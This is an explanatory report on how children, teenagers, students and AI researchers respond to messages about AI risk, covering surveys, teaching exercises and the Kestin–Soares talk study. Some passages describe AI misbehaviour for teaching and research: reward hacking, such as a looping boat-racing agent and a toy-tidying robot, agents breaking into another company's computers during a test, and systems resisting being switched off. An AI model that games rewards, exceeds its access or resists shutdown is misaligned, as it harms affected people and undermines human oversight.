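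UNICEF, the United Nations agency for children, advises on policies and AI systems rather than providing a series of lessons. One of the requirements in the third version of its advice, UNICEF Innocenti's *Guidance on AI and Children* (2025), is to prepare children for present and future developments in AI. The accompanying web page, UNICEF's *Guidance on AI and children* (2025), also offers guides for parents and teenagers, but these date from 2021, before most families had heard of chatbots like ChatGPT.

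Neither the 19 competences nor AI4K12's chart on society covers loss of human control over AI. The nearest topics are when a person should override a self-driving car and which uses of AI to regulate. Leaving out loss of control is easy to defend for six-year-olds but harder for secondary school pupils, who can read about runaway AI agents in the news and may want a teacher's help to judge those stories.

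The framework already contains much of what a teacher would need. Its list of basic knowledge covers the varying degrees of autonomy AI systems have and the fact that some learn by trial and error, guided by rewards. It doesn't cover what happens when a reward leaves out something people care about. At the basic level, children learn that AI is a tool that produces outputs from patterns in data. This description, like the similar one from the FrameWorks Institute, prepares them poorly for software that takes actions.

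### Training a classifier to make mistakes

Children can learn some of this without a computer. In one exercise from the OECD and European Union, they sort pictures of rubbish. They discuss why sorting at random would fail, then give strict rules to a classmate who plays a robot and watch what happens when a picture doesn't fit the rules. Finally, they consider how patterns in collected data, such as a class survey, could improve the robot's decisions.

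A classifier, which is a program that assigns things to categories, lets them see a real system learn. AI4K12 suggests that children in grades 3 to 5 build one and write a "model card" that describes its purpose, training data, accuracy and limits. A teacher could use deliberately biased examples, as in this lesson with invented numbers:

1. The children photograph 30 clear plastic bottles, which they label "recycle", and 30 food scraps, which they label "don't recycle".
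2. They train a classifier on these 60 pictures with a free tool such as Google's Teachable Machine.
3. They test it on 20 new pictures of bottles, of which 10 are clear and 10 are green. It recognises all the clear bottles but only 3 of the green ones.
4. They look at the 7 mistakes and guess that the classifier relied on the bottles being clear.
5. They add green bottles to the training pictures, train the classifier again and test it on pictures it hasn't processed before.
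6. They write the model card, including the items it still gets wrong.

The classifier in step 3 is right 13 times out of 20, or 65% of the time. It is right about every clear bottle but fewer than a third of the green ones, which the average doesn't show. Children who have done this sum can understand how facial recognition might look accurate overall and still fail for one group of people.

The lesson also shows that a machine can learn something other than what its makers intended, which is one reason researchers worry about advanced AI. But a bottle classifier's mistakes are only wrong labels, so to understand agents, children need an example in which the machine acts.

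In a classroom game, one child could write a rule for awarding points, such as one point for each toy that is off the floor. Another child plays a robot that cares only about points and looks for the easiest way to get them, perhaps by piling all the toys on the bed. The class then rewrites the rule, and the child playing the robot looks for another loophole. After a few rounds, the children may notice how hard it is to write a rule without loopholes.

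Some existing exercises may already be out of date. In its chart, AI4K12 has children in grades 3 to 5 look for the flaws that give away deepfakes, which are fake images or videos made with AI, but warns that the technology will improve. Langer and colleagues asked their 37 children whether texts and pictures came from the SmartBot or from Ms. Shelby. The children were right 49% of the time, no better than guessing, while a group of adults were right 59% of the time. The AI examples came from systems that are now old, and newer ones leave fewer flaws. Langer and colleagues recommend teaching children to check information against several sources rather than focusing on spotting fakes.

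### Did the lesson make trust more accurate?

A lesson that makes children trust AI less isn't necessarily a success. Suppose a chatbot gets seven of ten questions right. One child accepts only the seven correct answers. Another accepts four correct answers and all three wrong ones. Both children accepted seven answers, and they might say the same thing if asked how much they trust the chatbot, but only the first child's trust matched which answers were correct.

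A controlled evaluation would therefore need a mixture of right and wrong answers. Researchers could randomly assign some classes to have the lesson now and others to have it next term, ask every class to judge the same answers, and compare how many correct and incorrect ones each group accepted. They would also need to retest the classes months later. The OECD and European Union offer their classroom activities as examples for teachers to adapt, which isn't evidence that the activities help children tell right answers from wrong ones.

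PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, will measure media and AI literacy for the first time in 2029. The results will allow comparisons between countries, but they can't show which lessons worked, because countries with high scores may differ from the rest in many ways besides their lessons. The test also won't cover primary school children.

Teachers' preparation will matter too. According to the framework, nearly 40% of teachers in OECD school systems had received training on AI in 2024, so most had not. A lesson that works when its designers are present might work less well when the teacher is learning the subject alongside the class.

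Simply using technology doesn't seem to replace teaching. In Langer and colleagues' study, children who used devices more at home were worse at telling AI content from human work (correlation −0.52). The sample was small, and the devices may not be the cause. The team suggests, for example, that frequent users may have been so used to polished AI pictures that they mistook the older, cruder ones for human work.

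### Lessons from nuclear war and climate change

Adults have previously had to decide how much to tell children about a possible catastrophe. After the nuclear war film *The Day After* aired on American television, the communication researcher Joanne Cantor and two colleagues telephoned parents to ask how their children had reacted. They reported in 1986 that children under 12 had been much less disturbed than teenagers. Cantor's explanation is that young children mostly fear things that look or sound frightening, while older ones can also be frightened by an idea.

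Parents don't notice everything their children feel, so the younger children may have been more upset than they seemed. But if Cantor is right, a picture of a robot with glowing red eyes could upset a six-year-old more than a calm sentence about losing control of AI, though the same sentence might keep a 13-year-old awake.

Research on climate change deals with worry that lasts longer. The psychologist Maria Ojala surveyed 293 Swedish 12-year-olds for a study published in 2012. Children who concentrated on what they could do about the problem were more engaged with it, but they also worried more and felt worse in general. Those who found reasons for hope, for instance by trusting that other people were working on it, tended to be both engaged and happier. Children who played down the problem tended to be less engaged. The survey can't show that teaching children to look for hope makes them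 feel better, because cheerful children may find it easier to be hopeful.

Adults' actions may matter as well. Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries in 2021, and 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change. Distress was greater among those who thought their government was failing to respond. The respondents were older than the children in Ojala's study, and again the survey can't show what caused the distress.

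Only some of this is likely to apply to AI. A child worried about the climate can cycle to school or plant a tree and feel that she has helped a little. She has no obvious way to help prevent an AI catastrophe, which in this respect is more like nuclear war. Scientists also agree that the climate is warming, but experts disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction.

A teacher therefore can't honestly tell children that extinction is certain, or promise that somebody has the danger under control. She can truthfully say that many people are trying to make AI safe and that they disagree about how dangerous it will become. This may or may not reassure a child. Neither Langer and colleagues nor Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi explained catastrophic AI risk to the children they studied, so advice on doing so has to rely on research about other dangers.

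### One problem, explained at two ages

Suppose an adult wants to explain that an AI agent can pursue a goal in a way nobody intended. To an 8-year-old, she might say:

> Imagine a robot that gets a star every time it picks up a toy from your floor. It picks up a toy, drops it and picks it up again, all day long. It gets hundreds of stars, and your room is still a mess. The robot found a way to get stars that nobody had thought of. It isn't being naughty or cross with you. Some computer programs do this too. The people who build these programs try to find and fix these surprises, but they don't always find them all.

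This version doesn't explain how a program learns or say that the results could be serious. Some children believe that AI has feelings, so a child might think the robot enjoys getting stars. The adult can explain that a star is just a number the program adds up. Leaving out serious harm doesn't distort how the problem arises, but the child may conclude that such mistakes are always funny. If she asks whether a program could hurt someone, the true answer is yes. Without the last sentence, she might believe that grown-ups catch every mistake.

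A 12-year-old can follow real examples:

> An AI agent is a program that can work through many steps by itself, such as looking things up and writing computer code. People train some of these programs by giving them a higher score when they do well. In 2016, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to go round in circles hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race. This did no harm because it was only a game. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers during a test. Companies test their agents and limit what they can reach, but these protections sometimes fail. Some experts think that much more powerful AI could one day escape human control and kill huge numbers of people. Others think this is very unlikely.

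The most misleading part of the explanation is the step from the boat to the break-in. The boat went in circles because of how it earned points. The explanation gives no cause for the break-in, so a reader will probably assume it had the same one. The boat example also makes the problem look easy to solve, since a better scoring system would have kept the boat on course. Researchers also worry about programs that get good scores in training but have learned a different goal, which shows only when their situation changes. A 12-year-old doesn't need the details, but she should hear that a better scoring system may not be enough.

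The final two sentences may make it seem that experts are evenly split. The adult could remove them to keep the explanation calm, but a 12-year-old may well come across the claim about extinction online and might then wonder why nobody mentioned it.

The adult can check either child's understanding by describing a new case, such as a robot that gets a star for every dirty plate that disappears from the table. A child who suggests the robot might throw the plates in the bin has understood. If she says it might get angry and smash them, the adult should go back to the part about the robot not being cross.

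## How do teenagers and students respond to messages about AI's future?

A 12-year-old who hears that AI agents sometimes escape control will be choosing subjects, and then a career, within a few years. Older teenagers and students are already making those choices, so forecasts about AI and work are partly about their own futures. Much of the evidence about this audience comes from opinion polls, which measure how young people feel after hearing about AI from companies, teachers, parents and each other, but can't show which of those messages influenced them.

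### How young Americans turned against AI

The table shows how American adults under 30 have answered two questions. The Pew figures come from the surveys McClain and Park describe, and the others from Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), part of a series Gallup runs with Bentley University.

| Year | More concerned than excited (Pew) | More excited than concerned (Pew) | AI does more harm than good (Gallup) |
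|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 25% | – |
| 2022 | 29% | 19% | – |
| 2023 | 42% | 17% | 30% |
| 2024 | 39% | 19% | 27% |
| 2025 | 47% | 14% | 36% |
| 2026 | 55% | 11% | 47% |

Among under-30s, two-thirds of the rise in Pew's measure of concern about AI and all of the rise in Gallup's measure of harm came after 2024. The slight improvement that year may have been chance, since this age group makes up only a fraction of each sample.

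In 2023, 59% of Americans aged 50 to 64 were more concerned than excited about AI, 17 points above the under-30s. By 2026 their figure had dropped to 47%, 8 points below the under-30s. People aged 65 and over are still at 59%, so the under-30s, now at 55%, have roughly caught up with them.

Young adults are more pessimistic about AI's long-term effects than the oldest adults. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*, report on a February Pew survey of 5,119 adults. Among under-30s, 48% expected AI to affect society negatively over the next 20 years, compared with 35% of those aged 65 and over. Part of the gap arises because older people are more often unsure (21% against 8%). But negative answers outnumber positive ones by 3.4 to 1 among the youngest group and 2.3 to 1 among the oldest, so uncertainty can't explain the whole gap.

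Unfamiliarity is not an obvious explanation either, since two-thirds of under-30s use chatbots and 31% use them every day. In the 37-country Gallup survey, Americans who used AI daily were less worried than those who used it less often. The same may be true among young people, but as a group they use AI heavily and still view it negatively.

They have also lost trust in the companies. According to Gallup, the share of under-30s with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20% in a year, while the share with none rose from 29% to 41%. It is therefore harder for an AI company to reassure this audience than it was in 2025.

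Another Gallup (2026) survey, of 1,572 people aged 14 to 29, found a similar change of mood. The 74's *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of — and angry about — artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that they were less excited and hopeful than a year earlier, and angrier. Gallup's partners were the Walton Family Foundation and GSV Ventures, which invests in education technology, according to The Star's *Gen Z is using AI, but doesn’t feel great about it* (2026). GSV Ventures would presumably have preferred enthusiasm, so it is harder to dismiss the result as one the sponsors wanted.

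### Teenagers and students are more hopeful

American teenagers were more optimistic than adults under 30 about how AI would affect them personally. For *How Teens Use and View AI*, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,458 people aged 13 to 17 in the autumn of 2025. Of these teenagers, 36% expected AI to affect them positively over the next 20 years and 15% negatively. When Pew surveyed adults under 30 a few months later, 20% expected a positive effect and 37% a negative one. The teenagers were less optimistic about AI's effect on society, with 31% expecting it to be positive and 26% negative.

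One possible reason the teenagers were more hopeful than people in their twenties is that few 15-year-olds have applied for a job and heard nothing back. But the surveys also differed in other ways that could affect the results. Pew's partner recruited the teenagers through their parents, and there were five months of news between the two surveys. A single comparison also can't show whether today's teenagers will become less hopeful by 22 or stay more hopeful than people now in their twenties.

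University students may also be more hopeful about AI than other adults. The Policy Institute at King's College London commissioned Opinium to poll 1,000 British students and 2,000 members of the British public in April 2026. The resulting report, *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), found that 43% of students agreed that AI is positive for humanity, compared with 24% of the public. In the United States, Just Capital's *Does Gen Z Feel Ready To Thrive In an AI-Powered Economy?* found that 42% of current students and recent graduates aged 18 to 25 expected AI to do them more good than harm, though they were more negative about its effect on the country. A poll of "young people" can hide these differences, and a speaker who assumes that everyone at a university talk dreads AI may misjudge the audience.

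The gap between men and women is also wide. In the British survey, 52% of male students and 39% of female students thought AI was positive for humanity. More men said AI tools were improving their own ability to think (41%) than harming it (28%), while more women said the tools were harming it (46%) than improving it (26%).

### What they worry about

Young people's most common fear about AI is its effect on work, and it is growing. According to Gallup, the share of Americans aged 18 to 29 who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade rose from 62% to 75% in a year.

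Seismic's five-country survey of June 2025 had found the same fear among students. Trippenbach and colleagues report that 60% of the students worried they would struggle to find work in a world with AI, and 57% felt daunted by the future. These are early results from an organisation that wants the public to mobilise, but the later British survey, by a university institute, found similar worries. In that survey, 60% of students agreed that AI would have made the job market much tougher by the time current students graduate, and 62% expected AI to replace more than a quarter of entry-level jobs within three years. Only 26% of employers expected to replace that share in their own organisations.

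Students' views about jobs are less settled than these percentages suggest. When King's College London asked them to choose between two statements, 55% picked the one in which AI destroys far more jobs than it creates and causes widespread unemployment. Yet 51% agreed with a separate statement that AI would create enough new jobs to make up for those lost. These figures total 106%, so at least 6% of students gave both answers. Some may have agreed with whatever statement came next, as people often do in surveys, but others probably have no firm view and find both forecasts plausible.

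Asked about the next five years, 63% of respondents thought it likely that AI would eliminate half of entry-level office jobs, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had suggested in 2025. Half thought it likely that AI would eliminate 90 million jobs worldwide but create nearly twice as many. Both forecasts could come true, since the new jobs might be in other countries or need experience. The second was based on World Economic Forum figures that also covered other changes, such as ageing populations and the move to green energy, but the survey attributed it to AI alone.

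Teenagers worry about AI's effect on learning even more than its effect on work. McClain and colleagues asked respondents to explain in their own words how they expected AI to affect society. Among those who expected harm, 34% mentioned relying too much on AI or losing critical thinking and creativity, and about a quarter mentioned jobs. Gizmodo's *Gen Z's use of AI is plateauing* reports similar doubts from the Gallup survey of 14- to 29-year-olds, in which 42% thought AI would do more harm than good to critical thinking, though 56% thought it could speed up work.

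One in five Americans under 30 has used a chatbot for emotional support or advice, as have 12% of those aged 13 to 17. Yet adults under 30 largely expect AI to make human connection harder to find, according to McClain and Park.

Teenagers rarely mention existential risk unless someone asks about it. Only about a tenth of those who expected AI to harm society described it as a threat or open to misuse, which is fewer than 3 in 100 of all those surveyed. One girl wrote that "the wrong person could make AI turn against humans".

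*Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) asked 326 undergraduates directly about extinction risk from AI, and 40% agreed that it should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Half worried about their job prospects, and the same share worried about economic inequality. Harvard's student association commissioned the survey, and one of the survey's authors belonged to the AI Safety Student Team, a campus group interested in extinction risk. Even so, 40% is well below the 59% of American adults who endorsed a similar statement in Rethink Priorities' poll a year earlier, though different answer options could account for some of the gap.

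Opinion at Harvard may have changed since. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence in Elite Institutions*, in the Harvard Political Review, cites an autumn 2025 campus poll in which 54% called AI a threat. The article is about job insecurity, so this figure and the earlier one don't form a trend in concern about extinction.

### What can a course change?

Around half of the Harvard students who had taken a class on AI expected AI to exceed human abilities on almost all tasks within 30 years. Students who already expect rapid progress have more reason to enrol, so this doesn't show that the class persuaded them.

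Comparing students who took a course with those who didn't can overstate the course's effect. In an invented example, 100 students at a university sign up for an optional course on AI safety and 900 don't. Before the course, 60% of those who signed up think extinction from AI is a serious possibility, compared with 35% of the rest. Afterwards, the figures are 65% and 35%. A survey taken only at that point would find a gap of 30 percentage points, but 25 of those existed before the course, which caused at most 5.

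Questioning the same students before and after a course avoids that mistake but not others. In 2023 the education researcher Helen Zhang and colleagues described a summer workshop for American middle school pupils that combined technical lessons with ethics and careers. Afterwards, most pupils had a general understanding of ideas such as how a program learns from labelled examples. They could also identify bias in a system and suggest ways to reduce it. Nearly half described AI as a subject with personal, career and social implications as well as technical content.

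This suggests that children of that age can follow lessons on ethics and careers alongside the technical material. However, the study was exploratory and had no comparison group, and the pupils may have gained from extra attention or from answering the same questions twice. Pupils who spend part of the summer learning about AI are also likely to be keener than those required to take the course, so results would probably differ in a school that made it compulsory.

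Knowing more about AI won't necessarily make students like it more. In several studies published in 2025, the marketing researchers Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel found that people with lower AI literacy tended to be more open to using AI. They attribute this to a sense of magic that wears off once people understand how the technology works. If they are right, a good course may leave students better informed but less enthusiastic, and a college sponsored by an AI company might count that as a failure.

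Studies also need separate questions about knowledge, perceived risk, anxiety and career plans. Suppose a student learns how researchers test AI models for dangerous abilities. She might think a catastrophe is more likely, because the tests sometimes find them, and still feel calmer because she knows who is working on the problem.

### Does worry lead to action or helplessness?

A single measure of "AI anxiety" can combine several feelings. A widely used 2022 questionnaire by Yu-Yin Wang and Yi-Shun Wang has four parts, covering anxiety about learning to use AI, AI replacing people, misuse or malfunction, and human-like machines. A practical workshop might reduce a student's fear of using the software, while a discussion of runaway agents might raise her fear of malfunction. Her total score could then stay the same even though both sessions affected her.

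Research on climate anxiety is older and offers a rough comparison. In 2022 Charles Ogunbode and colleagues published survey results from 12,246 people in 32 countries. More anxious people had lower mental wellbeing in 31 of those countries. They were more likely to behave in environmentally friendly ways in 24 countries, but more likely to take part in activism in only 12. Anxiety may be linked to activism in fewer countries because protest is dangerous or seems futile in some places.

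How people respond to a threat also seems to depend on which emotion they feel about it. In an Australian survey published in 2021, Samantha Stanley and colleagues found that people who were angry about climate change tended to be more active and in better mental health than those who felt anxious or depressed about it. If the same holds for AI, the rising anger that Gallup found among 14- to 29-year-olds could be a better sign for campaigners, and possibly for the young people themselves, than rising anxiety would be.

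Acting with others may also help. In a survey of 284 American students published in 2022, Sarah Schwartz and colleagues found that climate anxiety was associated with symptoms of depression, but less strongly among students who took part in collective action, such as joining a campaign. The association was not weaker among students who took individual steps, such as recycling. This is mildly encouraging for AI, because students can join a group even though there are few steps they can take individually.

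All of these are surveys taken at one moment, so the causes could run the other way. A student with depression may be too tired to campaign, and a cheerful one may find it easier to act on fear. Experiments are better evidence. In one published in 2024, Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues tested 11 climate messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. A gloomy message about the consequences of climate change increased people's willingness to share information on social media the most. But none of the 11 increased the effort people put into a tedious task that paid for real trees, and several reduced it. A frightening video about AI might likewise spread widely among students without getting many of them to do anything else.

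Many young people say they are reconsidering their careers because of AI. JFF (2026), an American non-profit that works on training and employment, found that 44% of people aged 16 to 34 had thought about changing careers because of AI, against 4% of workers aged 55 and over. Across all ages, only 11% were actually changing careers. The Tech, the student newspaper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), surveyed 659 undergraduates in November 2025 and described AI's effect on their choice of subject and career as moderate (*LLM survey results*, 2025). Students with strong feelings about AI were probably more likely to reply.

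A few students have gone much further, including one who left MIT and went to work for the Center for AI Safety. She told Forbes in 2025 that she had feared AI might kill her before she could graduate. Her case shows that believing AI could cause human extinction can lead people to act, but she had a skill the field wanted and a job to go to. A 16-year-old with the same belief but no such skill or job may stop revising for exams.

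Campaigners who want to avoid that outcome often advise against making AI sound unstoppable. The FrameWorks team member writing in The Contrarian argues that promises of utopia and predictions of apocalypse both make it sound that way, because they leave people with nothing to decide. The writer recommends stressing that people build these products and that lawmakers can regulate them. The article cites Gallup's figures on young adults' growing pessimism, but no evidence of how they respond to such messages. The advice is politically reasonable, but it doesn't address the worry most young adults have about getting hired.

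### What young campaigners say, and what students ask for

Encode, an American group that began as Encode Justice, is probably the best-known youth-led organisation in this field. Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020, when she was 15, to oppose a Californian ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with a system using risk-assessment software. She objected that such software could treat some racial groups unfairly. In 2024, the group co-sponsored a Californian bill on catastrophic harm from the most powerful AI models, but the governor vetoed it.

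Encode started with a present harm and later added catastrophic risk, and it presents both as problems that lawmakers can do something about. Its members can also argue that they will live with the results for longer than older campaigners will. It is unclear whether this framing works on other young people, because those who join a campaign at 15 are not typical of their classmates, and a bill's sponsors need to persuade legislators more than teenagers.

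Students who aren't campaigners mostly seem to want information about what AI will mean for them. More than half of the undergraduates surveyed by Hirabayashi and colleagues wished that Harvard had more classes on the future impacts of AI. According to a press release from the Seismic Foundation, only 41% of students in its survey said their school or university had helped them understand AI's role in their future career. By contrast, nearly three in five American schoolchildren told Gallup that they would be adequately prepared to use AI in daily life after high school. The surveys covered different countries and ages, but the results may also differ because students can know how to use a chatbot without knowing how AI will affect the jobs they hope to get.

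Only 31% of British parents with children aged 11 to 29 told King's College London that they had talked to their children about how AI might affect their careers. Eton College's *Future Proofed or Left Behind* (2026) recommends that schools bring AI into careers lessons earlier, with case studies of how it is changing particular industries.

About six in ten British students knew that advertised entry-level jobs had become scarcer since 2022, but 19% thought there were more of them, twice the share among the general public. A careers adviser can tell students that the job site Adzuna recorded a 32% fall in these jobs between the release of ChatGPT and June 2025. She should add that AI is only one suspected cause, along with a weak economy and higher employment costs. According to a 2026 British government review, it was too early to say how much AI had contributed. If a student asks whether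 to give up on becoming a programmer, the adviser can show him which junior tasks employers have already handed to AI, but she can't tell him what the job will look like when he graduates.

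## Do specialists and policymakers respond differently from newcomers?

Scientists have often assumed that people reject expert opinion on the risks of nuclear power or vaccines because they don't know enough, and that teaching them the science should change their minds. Critics call this the deficit model. If the model holds for AI, specialists should largely agree with one another, and newcomers should move towards their views as they learn.

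### Knowledge, values and trust

The usual objection is that people also judge risks by their values. In 2012 the legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues published a survey that tested about 1,500 Americans on their scientific knowledge and skill with numbers, then asked them how dangerous climate change was. The people with the highest scores were the most divided, when they should have disagreed least if missing knowledge caused the disagreement. Higher scores went with slightly more worry among people who valued equality and collective responsibility, and with less worry among those who valued individual freedom and established authority. People who understand more science may be better at defending the side they already prefer.

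Trust also affects how people respond. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, the British government banned farmers in Cumbria from selling sheep because of radioactive fallout. Officials expected the ban to last about three weeks, but on some farms it lasted for years. The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers and found that they doubted later advice because of such mistakes, and because the scientists had ignored what farmers knew about how sheep graze the hills. More facts from the same scientists would probably not have persuaded them.

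*Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks arguments about AI into factual and evaluative premises. One of its examples is the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's case against existential risk. One premise, which the paper classes as factual, is that the warnings contradict themselves because they describe an AI clever enough to destroy the world yet derailed by a bug in its code. Another, which it classes as evaluative, is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. A critic could answer the factual premise by pointing to a highly capable system that failed because of a simple bug, but no example can settle how much proof a society should demand before it acts.

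For many people in the field, the real disagreement may be about how much evidence of danger is needed before anything changes. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that few machine learning researchers are confident that AI will turn out well, and that most just assume nothing needs to change until the evidence is overwhelming. The post offers this as an impression, but if it is right, two people could know the same facts and still disagree about what to do.

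### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), a small study, measured how people with different amounts of prior knowledge responded to the same arguments. Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard University on 11 March 2026 based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the audience answered the same questions on their phones before and after the event.

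Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using counterarguments he had collected from colleagues and people who work on AI safety. He asked, for example, whether language models might understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have, because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

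The main question was how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming AI companies went ahead largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89. Of these, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 gave the same answer. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

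| How much people had heard about the arguments | Number | Moved up | No change | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

(The remaining person had heard nothing about the arguments and, to judge from the totals, moved up.)

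The changes look more precise than they are, because people picked one of seven ranges instead of giving an exact percentage: under 5%, 5–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80%, 80–95% and above 95%. Kestin and Soares then replaced each range with its midpoint, so "40–60%" became 50% and "60–80%" became 70%. Moving by one range therefore counts as 10 points at the ends of the scale and 17.5 or 20 points elsewhere. A rise from 59% to 61% would count as 20 points, and a rise from 41% to 59% would count as no change.

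An average rise of 12 points among 15 people is 180 points in total. Nine of them moved up, by an average of 20 points each, which is one bin in the middle of the scale. In the group with moderate exposure, 12 people moving up one bin each could have added at most 240 points, but the group's total was about 310, so some people must have moved up more than one bin.

Two of the ten self-described experts account for the group's whole change, and each probably moved down one bin. Kestin and Soares treat this result as tentative, and the table gives little reason to think that experts differ from people who had heard a great deal. Even if experts were as likely to move up as that group (22%), about one in twelve samples of ten experts would include nobody who moved up.

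### Did the newcomers learn something?

The deficit model seems to fit the newcomers, who changed their minds after hearing arguments that were new to them. People who had already read those arguments had presumably taken them into account before they arrived. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were also better able to appreciate the counterarguments.

But the model doesn't predict one result from the same survey. Before the talk, people who had heard a great deal about the risk gave estimates similar to those of people who had heard little. This may be because people who have studied the arguments and rejected them have little reason to attend a talk with this title.

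The audience was also unusually worried before the talk. Its median estimate was in the 40–60% range, while the median AI researcher had answered 5% to a similar question in 2023. The Harvard question asked people to assume that companies went largely unimpeded, which the researchers' question did not, and this probably raised the Harvard estimates. Before the talk, 93% of the 89 agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement about extinction, and afterwards 96% did. A less worried audience might have moved further, since it had more room to, or might have dismissed Soares altogether.

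This was a before-and-after survey with no comparison group. Kestin and Soares calculate that the results are 3,734 times as probable under the hypothesis that upward moves were more common than downward ones as under the hypothesis that the two were equally common. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the shift could have come from good arguments, a charming speaker or a wish to be polite. The polling was anonymous, which reduces but doesn't remove the pressure to please.

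Two details of the survey could also have exaggerated the difference between newcomers and others. Kestin and Soares asked about prior exposure only after the event, when people who found the talk eye-opening might have decided they had known only "a little" beforehand. Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second, and some may have left because they were unconvinced. The speaker and the moderator also wrote the paper, and Soares campaigns for the view the audience moved towards.

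People also became more confident in their estimates, especially those with little previous exposure, whose confidence rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that the audience had really updated its beliefs. Growing confidence doesn't show that the new estimates were more accurate, because a persuasive talk with a mistaken conclusion could have the same effect. To find out how much the arguments mattered, researchers could randomly assign half the ticket-holders to a talk on another subject and compare the two audiences a month later.

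### What AI researchers find convincing

People who build AI systems know far more about the technology than most newcomers, but they may know little about the arguments that AI poses a catastrophic risk. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, nearly all selected from those who had submitted papers to two leading conferences. About three-quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

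Gates presented researchers with some of the main arguments for AI risk, including the claim that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers wanted and that this is dangerous. The researchers were split. Those who disagreed often thought that engineers would solve the problem in the normal course of their work, or that tests would catch it before anyone released the system. They had just heard the argument, so their doubts didn't come from being unfamiliar with it.

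Five to six months later, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. These figures are high for a single conversation, but the interviewed researchers were describing their own changes to a project that hoped to interest them in the subject, and again there was no comparison group.

Later in 2022, Gates and Collin Burns asked 28 machine learning researchers to rate eight introductions to AI safety by how much they liked, agreed with and learned from each one. The favourite was a series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a fellow machine learning researcher, about how AI systems acquire unexpected abilities as they grow. A talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on power-seeking AI came last. The researchers preferred technical material by people in their own field, and complained about philosophy, speculation and an emphasis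 on fear. They gave low ratings to several texts often recommended by people who already worry about AI.

*What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling* did not measure whether any of the material changed researchers' minds, so the fact that they liked Steinhardt's posts is not enough reason for campaigners to send them to every AI researcher they know. In the LessWrong comments, several readers objected that the posts barely mention existential risk. Researchers may have liked them because they contain little to disagree with. One reader proposed switching the authors' names to see whether researchers were responding to the arguments or to the author's standing. Gates thought that status mattered but doubted that the project had the money, or access to enough researchers, to test it.

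Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, measured changes of mind. Field surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in AI, during a Cambridge fellowship that also supports AI safety researchers. One question asked how well they knew certain terms, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding being switched off. 63% had either never heard of the term or had only heard of it, and another 21% knew it well or fairly well. The paper's abstract incorrectly states that only 21% had heard of it.

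Respondents who knew the safety terms less well tended to be less concerned, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity rather than disagreement, but the evidence for this is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the answers. About one respondent in ten was a safety researcher. Safety researchers know the terms from their work and are much more worried than the other respondents, so they alone could produce much of this small correlation.

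Most respondents thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, whether or not they knew the vocabulary. The correlations between familiarity and this view were also close to zero (−0.06 to 0.09).

In Field's data, respondents who knew more about Markov random fields, a fairly advanced tool for modelling probabilities, were more likely to think that AI capable of outperforming humans was too far away to worry about. That correlation, 0.28, is slightly stronger than the one between knowing about instrumental convergence and taking catastrophe seriously. A sceptic could therefore argue that people worry about AI because they don't know enough machine learning. This explanation and the opposite one, that people are unworried because they don't know enough about AI safety, both assume that knowledge shapes opinion, but people also study the subjects they already think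 important.

Halfway through the survey, Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short texts. Three were warnings about dangerous technology, by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a Wired article about preventing the misuse of AI. None changed people's views significantly. Field thinks this reflects firmly held worldviews. But only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

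Respondents liked Russell's text best. Some of the comments on the readings repeat the complaints Gates and Burns heard. One person found no evidence, just "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another rejected predicting AI's future by extending a line on a graph. Communicators can now partly answer these complaints by describing real incidents, such as OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, but sceptics can still ask what an incident during a test implies about systems nobody has built yet.

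### When both sides know the subject

Even leading researchers disagree, and a lack of knowledge doesn't easily explain why. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) describes interviews with 25 of them in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The interviewees were divided over whether it would lead to explosive growth in AI's abilities, with academics more sceptical than people at the leading companies.

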